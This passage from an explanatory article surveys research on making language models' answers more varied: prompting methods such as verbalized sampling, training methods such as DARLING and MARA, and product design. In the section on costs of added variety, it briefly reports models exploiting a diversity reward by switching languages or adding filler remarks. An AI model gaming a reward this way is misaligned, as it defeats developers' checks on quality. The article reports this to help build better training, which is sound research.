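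Verbalized sampling sometimes made small models' output less varied. It raised the overlap in wording between Llama 3.1 8B's mathematics problems from 0.77 to 0.87, probably because models tend to reuse phrasing within a long list.

*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) also questions whether the probabilities help. When simply asked to list all the answers to an easy question, GPT-4o covered 90% of the valid ones in its first 50 answers, compared with 69% under the original verbalized-sampling prompt. Much of that gap came from the instruction's position, because a plain instruction to list answers did no better than the verbalized-sampling prompt when placed in the system prompt.

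*When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) reports a favourable result from using a version of the method over several turns to invent test scenarios for AI agents. Removing the method increased overlap in wording by 0.14, and the most capable models benefited most from using it. But the paper compared the method with asking for one scenario at a time, so asking for a plain list might have worked as well. On this evidence, asking for several answers in one reply is reliably useful with large models, and adding probabilities helps with only some tasks.

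### Asking for an unusual answer

A simpler approach is to ask for something unusual. In an earlier round of the one-word census, Parikh asked 44 models to "Name an unusual fruit". They gave 12 different fruits, compared with 4 for the plain question. But durian made up 44% of the answers and rambutan 34%, and the top three made up 84%.

Two people who sent that request to randomly chosen models would have got the same fruit nearly a third of the time, compared with about 70% of the time for the plain question, an estimate based on apple's 83% share in the full census. Adding the word "unusual" therefore helped, but most answers were the standard example of an unusual fruit. Someone who wants a different answer from other people making the same request gains less than the count of 12 suggests.

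### Personas, random strings and later turns

Giving the model a persona can have the same weakness, because users who all choose "a startling poet" send the same prompt. Schaeffer's poet prompt still produced more varied metaphors than the other four prompts. Giving different users different personas might increase variety further, but the experiment used only one persona.

*String Seed of Thought* (2025) adds randomness more directly. The model writes a random string, then applies a fixed rule to turn it into a choice. To choose among ten fruits, for instance, it could convert the characters to numbers, add them up and use the last digit. With this method, models came close to the probabilities that a prompt asked for, such as an even split between two actions. It worked best in highly capable models and with longer reasoning. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026), which surveys methods of this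 kind, also lists prompting in several languages.

A random string can spread a model's choices evenly over a list, but the model must still generate the list. If it lists ten fruits and durian isn't among them, no string will select durian.

Users can also ask for another answer in a later turn. The model's earlier answers are then in its context, so it can avoid repeating them. In the Tülu experiment, however, repeated requests for another poem produced less variety after DPO, as did requests for plain lists. *Verbalized Sampling* also describes a combined version, in which the user asks for five answers with probabilities and then for five more. This version gave the widest coverage of correct answers on the factual lists.

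Supplying personal context helps the answer fit the user's circumstances, but it may also narrow the range of answers they see, as saved preferences did in Tan and colleagues' experiment. A user who wants both relevance and variety can describe the situation and then ask for several courses of action.

### Whether prompting is enough

Karouzos and colleagues conclude from their work on Olmo 3 that the loss of diversity "cannot be addressed at inference time alone", meaning while a finished model is in use. They tested this by switching off the Think models' reasoning. They didn't test prompts that ask for lists or probabilities, so their result doesn't rule out the gains from such prompts.

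The two sides also measure different things. Karouzos and colleagues sampled repeated answers to the same request, while verbalized sampling changes the request, for example by asking for five answers with probabilities. A model that tells the same coffee joke nearly every time can still produce many others when asked for a list. Training determines what people get by default, and most people probably don't ask for answers this way.

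A good prompt seems to recover only part of the lost diversity. Tülu's poems still lacked about a third of the base model's diversity. *Not All Layers Need Tuning* (2026) returned some layers of post-trained models to their pretrained state and gave the altered and unaltered models the same verbalized-sampling prompt. The altered models covered more correct answers in all three families tested, so the prompt alone had not brought out everything the pretrained layers could supply.

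Another limit is that general requests for diverse mathematics problems rarely produced ones about finding the mistake in a student's reasoning. A teacher who asked for that kind specifically would probably get it, but would have to know it was missing. Karouzos and colleagues are therefore right about default answers, and probably about full recovery, but their conclusion understates how much variety a user can get from a finished model.

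Variety within a list does not guarantee variety between users. The creative-writing tests pooled 30 outputs per topic from replies that contained five each. If every user got the same five jokes and told the first one, they would all tell the same joke, but if software picked one at random for each user, two users would match 20% of the time.

### Length, waiting and effort

Five answers take about five times as much text as one. This hardly matters for jokes, but five 500-word stories come to 2,500 words, and a product that shows only one story discards the rest. Someone who wants 30 answers anyway can get them in six calls instead of 30 by requesting five at a time, with about the same amount of text. Very long lists are a poor way to save calls because *Verbalized Sampling* found that quality falls when a prompt asks for too many answers at once. Methods that need long reasoning or several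 turns add further delay.

The user also has to realise that many other people get the same first answer, and then has to read the options and choose one, which is harder for advice than for jokes. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that a company could put the extra wording in its system prompt or rewrite requests automatically. Users would then not need to learn anything, but the software would have to recognise which requests call for variety.

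## Changing training and product design to keep answers varied

Good prompts help only the people who use them, so several research groups have tried to make models give more varied answers by default. Most of their methods change preference training or reinforcement learning, where a small difference in reward can push nearly all the probability onto one answer.

### Choosing different pairs to compare

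DPO trains a model on pairs of answers, usually the one a reward model scores highest and the one it scores lowest. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Preference Optimization*, keep DPO's formula and change only how the pairs are chosen. The model writes many answers to a request, and a reward model scores them. The preferred answer is the most unusual of those scoring near the top, and the rejected answer is the most ordinary of those scoring near the bottom. An answer can count as unusual because the model rarely gives it, it contains rare words, or a language model judges it unusual.

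In one test, Llama 3.1 8B generated a fictional person's first name, birthplace and job 10,000 times. Distinct values made up 24% of its valid outputs on average. DPO with fresh answers sampled during training cut this share to 9%, while the new method raised it to 54% with almost no change in the reward score. The abstract's figure of a 45.6% gain over DPO is the difference in percentage points, and the new method's share was more than six times that of DPO.

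The team also asked the models for five words that could appear in a story with a given title. The lists contained 74.6% more distinct words than those produced after DPO training, and their average reward was 6.4% lower. The abstract calls this an increase in "story diversity". But when the original Llama model turned the lists into short stories, the stories contained only 15% more distinct words, and their reward was about 2% lower. Counting words also can't show whether the plots differed.

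### Rewarding answers that differ from the rest

Reinforcement learning usually samples a group of answers to each request, so the reward for one answer can depend on the others. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* introduces a method called DARLING, which uses the reward

R_new(y_i) = quality(y_i) × (share of the other answers that differ in meaning from y_i)

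Suppose a model writes four jokes about programming, each with a quality of 0.9, and two of them use the same pun on "bug". Each of those two differs from two of the three other jokes, so its reward is 0.9 × 2/3 = 0.6. The remaining two differ from all the others and keep the full 0.9. Training therefore reinforces the less common jokes more strongly.

The paper's two Llama models were trained on 10,000 requests from real chatbot users and tested on *NoveltyBench*, which counts the meaningfully different answers in a set of ten. The win rate in the table is how often GPT-4o preferred the model's answer to a standard one, adjusted for length.

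| Model and training | Different answers out of ten | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, before training | 5.28 | 31.9% |
| Reward for quality only | 2.08 | 48.7% |
| Diverse preference optimisation | 4.34 | 43.5% |
| DARLING | 5.49 | 55.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, before training | 2.95 | 44.6% |
| Reward for quality only | 2.31 | 73.3% |
| DARLING | 4.26 | 80.4% |

DARLING did best on both measures. But the classifier that compared answers during training had learned from the same human labels as the benchmark's classifier. Part of the gain in variety may therefore come from optimizing for that kind of classifier, and human readers might see a smaller difference.

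An example in the paper also shows a side effect. A user asked for one shop that sells leather wallets and did not want an explanation. Before training, the 70B model answered "Amazon" all four times. After training, it named Fossil once, Coach once and Bellroy twice, but it added an explanation each time.

Sinha and colleagues correct the reward differently, by dividing it by the answer's frequency in the group. If six of eight answers are apple, one is mango and one is banana, and each earns a reward of 1, apple's reward becomes 1/0.75, or 1.33, and the others' rewards become 8. This cancels the advantage that common answers get from being sampled more often. In theory, training then makes each answer's probability proportional to its original reward.

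They tested this inverse probability scaling on puzzles with a known set of valid solutions and measured the share of those solutions that the trained model found. Compared with ordinary reinforcement learning, the method raised that share from 16% to 44% for puzzles about cause and effect, from 32% to 90% for reconstructing three-dimensional structures, and from 10% to 61% for logical rules. These figures count only valid solutions but do not measure how often an individual answer was right.

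The method needs answers that software can sort and count, which is easy for puzzles and hard for advice. It also doesn't work directly with algorithms that rely on a learned estimate of future reward, such as PPO, a common choice for RLHF. A target proportional to reward can also favour poor answers if there are enough of them. If one excellent answer gets a reward of 1 and a hundred weak ones get 0.1 each, the weak answers together get 91% of the probability. A checking program that gives wrong answers a reward of zero avoids this, but a reward model for stories rarely gives exact zeros.

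### A three-answer example of MARA

MARA, the correction from GX-Chen and colleagues, changes the target distribution of reinforcement learning. Suppose a model has to write a metaphor comparing time to a river, a weaver or a sandwich. The table gives each metaphor's probability under the reference model and its reward. The penalty weight β is 0.1.

| Metaphor | Reference model | Reward | Ordinary target | Reward with MARA | Target with MARA |
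|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| River | 80% | 0.90 | 96.3% | 0.90 | 50.0% |
| Weaver | 5% | 0.85 | 3.7% | 1.18 | 50.0% |
| Sandwich | 15% | 0.20 | 0.02% | 0.20 | 0.01% |

Ordinary training multiplies each reference probability by exp(R/β), which leaves the river with 96.3%. MARA first sets a threshold for a good answer, here 0.8, which the river and the weaver pass. It then picks the good answer with the highest reference probability as an anchor, z, which is the river. Every good answer y gets a new reward:

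R_new(y) = R(z) + β [ln π_ref(z) − ln π_ref(y)]

For the weaver, this is 0.90 + 0.1 × ln(0.80/0.05), or 1.18. The bonus exactly offsets the weaver's low reference probability, so the two good metaphors end up equally likely. The sandwich is below the threshold, so it keeps its original reward.

The result depends heavily on the threshold. At 0.1, the sandwich would also count as good, and each metaphor would get a third of the probability. MARA treats all answers above the threshold as equally good, so the weaver's slightly lower reward no longer reduces its probability. The method also equalises probability across individual texts rather than across ideas. If the model could write a hundred good versions of the river metaphor and only ten of the weaver, the river would still get 91% of the output.

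This may help explain the mixed results on real chatbot requests. The number of different answers from Qwen3-1.7B rose from 3.88 with the unmodified algorithm to 4.14 or 4.62 with MARA, depending on the form of the penalty. Scores from a reward model not used in training also rose, from 1.28 to 1.45 or 1.60. But variety measured by embeddings stayed about as low as after ordinary training. On the project's web page, GX-Chen and colleagues describe MARA as improving diversity "with no loss in quality" and do not mention this exception. MARA worked better on the simpler task of producing a 1 or a 2, where the model learned in many runs to give both numbers about equally often.

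Other researchers change the penalty instead of the reward. In *The Choice of Divergence*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) use penalties that discourage a model from losing solutions it could give before training. This improved accuracy on mathematics and database queries, both on the first attempt and over several attempts. Simply weakening the penalty, however, often makes training unstable, according to *SAGE* (2026), which can lead the model to exploit flaws in the reward or get fewer first attempts right.

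### Fine-tuning towards a target spread

These methods try to add variety among good answers, but a model can also vary too much. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* compares a model with a target population by means of the collision probability, which is the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt match:

C(p) = Σ_a p(a)²

Here p(a) is the share of responses that give answer a. The collision ratio is the model's collision probability divided by the population's. If people split evenly between two answers, their collision probability is 0.5. A model that splits 90–10 has a collision probability of 0.82 and a ratio of 1.64. The model is too uniform if the ratio is above 1 and too varied if it is below 1.

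The paper fine-tuned four small Gemma and Qwen models on people's answers to three large opinion surveys. Each prompt described a demographic group and listed the permitted answers. Before fine-tuning, three models had median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, and the fourth was close to 1, the human level. With more than about 3,000 examples, all four came within 10% of 1 on every survey. Training on fewer examples could move a model further from the human level, and the model that began closest to it reached a ratio of 2.22 on one survey before it recovered.

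The examples of excess variety came from programming. The paper compared the structure of the models' Python programs with that of programs people had submitted for the same problems. Both Qwen models' programs were more varied than people's, and both Gemma models' programs were less varied. The ratio of model variety to human variety ranged from 0.74 to 1.64, and fine-tuning on the human programs moved it closer to 1 for all four models.

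A theorem in the paper explains why the spread should approach the target from either side. If p is the human distribution and q is the model's, then

|C(p) − C(q)| ≤ √KL(p ‖ q)

SFT on enough human answers reduces the divergence on the right-hand side, which limits how far apart the two collision probabilities can be. But similar collision probabilities don't imply a small divergence. If 70% of people say "yes" and the model says "no" 70% of the time, the collision ratio is 1 even though the model usually gives the minority answer.

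These results do not necessarily contradict Fortier and colleagues' finding that SFT data barely introduced new answers. Their main test added one unexpected metaphor per topic to about a thousand other examples, while the survey models were trained on thousands of people's answers. The survey prompts also listed every option, so the models only had to redistribute probability among the listed answers. The Python prompts listed no options, but that test measured the spread of program structures, not whether a model had learned a solution it could not write before.

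### Matching the spread of people's answers

Making answers as varied as possible is a different aim from matching the distribution of views in a population. If 70% of people support a policy and 30% oppose it, the most varied answers would be split evenly, while answers that matched the population would be split 70–30. Matching is harder because developers need to know the right proportions as well as the acceptable answers. Matching is one aim of pluralistic alignment, the effort to make models serve people with different values.

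Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025), in *Spectrum Tuning*, distinguish between covering all the valid answers, giving them in the right proportions, and adjusting to new information about a person or group. They collected more than 90 tasks, including opinion surveys, poems and draws of random numbers. Each training example has a description of the task followed by several answers from the same source in random order. The model learns to predict each answer from the description and the answers before it, so it has to start with a wide range of possibilities and narrow it as it sees more answers.

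Spectrum Tuning mainly improved the probabilities that models assigned to possible answers. One test gave a model some of a person's answers to the World Values Survey and asked it to predict another. The usual assistant version of Gemma 3 12B predicted 40.4% correctly, and the version with Spectrum Tuning predicted 42.6%. But the typical probability assigned to the person's actual answer rose from about 2% to 26%, compared with 22% for the base model. The usual assistant was therefore far too confident in its wrong predictions. On free-text tasks, Spectrum Tuning mostly matched the base models without surpassing them.

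Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Sample What You Say*, address a related problem, which is that models can state the right proportions without following them. When told to simulate a coin that lands on heads 0.5% of the time, a small Qwen assistant gave heads a probability of 67.8%. Larger untrained models did no better on the paper's broader tests, and the best method without training removed only 19% of the error. The researchers then used reinforcement learning with the reward

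A_i = 2 [q(x_i) − p_−i(x_i)]

where q(x_i) is the target share of answer x_i, and p_−i(x_i) is its share among the other answers in the group. If the target for mango is 30% and mango makes up 10% of the other answers, its reward is 0.4. If it makes up 50%, its reward is −0.4. A rare answer therefore earns a reward only when it is rarer than it should be, whereas DARLING favours rare answers however common they ought to be.

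After this training, the probability of heads fell to 4.1%, which is much better but still eight times the probability specified in the prompt. The training took one to three hours on a graphics processor and mostly preserved the model's other abilities, which supervised training on the same targets had damaged. The method works only when the possible answers form a finite list and someone can specify the target.

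*Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) also reports damage to other abilities. Fine-tuning on people's opinions about politics or COVID brought a model closer to human answers on topics outside the training data, such as trust in institutions. But a model fine-tuned on very short answers from the quiz show *Family Feud* became noticeably worse at writing stories and jokes. Training a model to match people's answers in one format can therefore reduce variety or quality in another.

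*PolyAlign* (Teja, Khan and colleagues, 2026) uses separate human targets for different languages, kinds of conversation, types of response and lengths. In English and Chinese tests, this made responses more natural for their setting while keeping the models competitive at ordinary tasks.

Matching the distribution of answers in a population can be the wrong aim when a model gives advice. If 30% of a population holds a minority view, a researcher simulating a survey wants 30% of the model's answers to express that view, but someone asking for advice does not want the advice they get to depend on chance. The choice of population also matters, since a model that matched American respondents would misrepresent people elsewhere.

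### What added variety can cost

Training for variety can make answers less reliable. In Lanchantin and colleagues' short-story experiments, widening the pools of good and bad answers to half the range of scores produced 30% more distinct words than ordinary DPO, but lowered the reward by about 7%. DARLING scored 31.1% on a set of hard prompts, compared with 33.9% for training on quality alone, though the margins of error overlap.

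The loss can be avoided, because trying different methods can help a model find correct answers. In competition mathematics, compared with training on correctness alone, DARLING raised accuracy on a single attempt by 3.5 percentage points for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model and 1.9 points for a 14-billion-parameter one. The chance that at least one of 128 attempts was right rose by 7.6 points for the smaller model and 10.2 for the larger.

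Models can also exploit a diversity measure. When *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* rewarded unusual four-word sequences instead of differences in meaning, models working on mathematics problems switched to other languages or added remarks about how hard the problem was. Their accuracy on a single attempt fell slightly below that of a model trained without a diversity reward. A classifier based on meaning is harder to fool this way, but it also makes mistakes. As another safeguard, *Forty Shades of Blue* gives the diversity reward only when an answer's quality exceeds a threshold set for that prompt. The threshold is meant to rule out wordy and irrelevant answers as well as changes of language.

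A quality threshold doesn't help if the reward doesn't score good answers above bad ones. Sinha and colleagues warn that greater diversity can preserve undesirable answers when the reward does not penalise them enough. On a medical question, a fluent wrong answer might pass the threshold, and a method such as MARA would then make it as likely as the correct one. Developers would need to add a factual check for such questions or leave them out of the diversity training.

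Varying the answers to personal questions can be unfair. If a reward model rates "leave" and "stay" as equally good replies to "Should I leave my job?", MARA aims to give each half the probability, so two people in the same position could get opposite advice by chance. Spectrum Tuning partly addresses this because its models learn to adjust their predictions to information about a person, but a model that can predict what someone would say may still not advise them well.

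### Variety built into the product

A company can also add variety without retraining the model, for example by showing several drafts, but drafts from a narrow model will often be the same. If a model gives its most common answer 80% of the time, three independent drafts will all contain that answer 51% of the time, and a user would need 14 drafts for a 95% chance of seeing a different one. Software that grouped drafts by idea and showed one from each group would save the user from reading duplicates, but it would still have to generate them.

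Style presets, which let a user choose a tone such as formal or playful, probably change wording more than ideas. Qiu and colleagues found that assistants can sound different while making much the same points. Letting users switch models has a similar limit, because models that don't give the most common answer tend to give the second most common one. A setting that prompts the assistant for a different approach, and for an explanation of how it differs from the first, would address the content more directly.

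Developers could help users judge these features by publishing diversity figures with each new model. Separate collision ratios for stories, opinions and advice would be more informative than a single average, if each is measured against human answers and reported alongside accuracy. Developers should test the finished product as well as the API.
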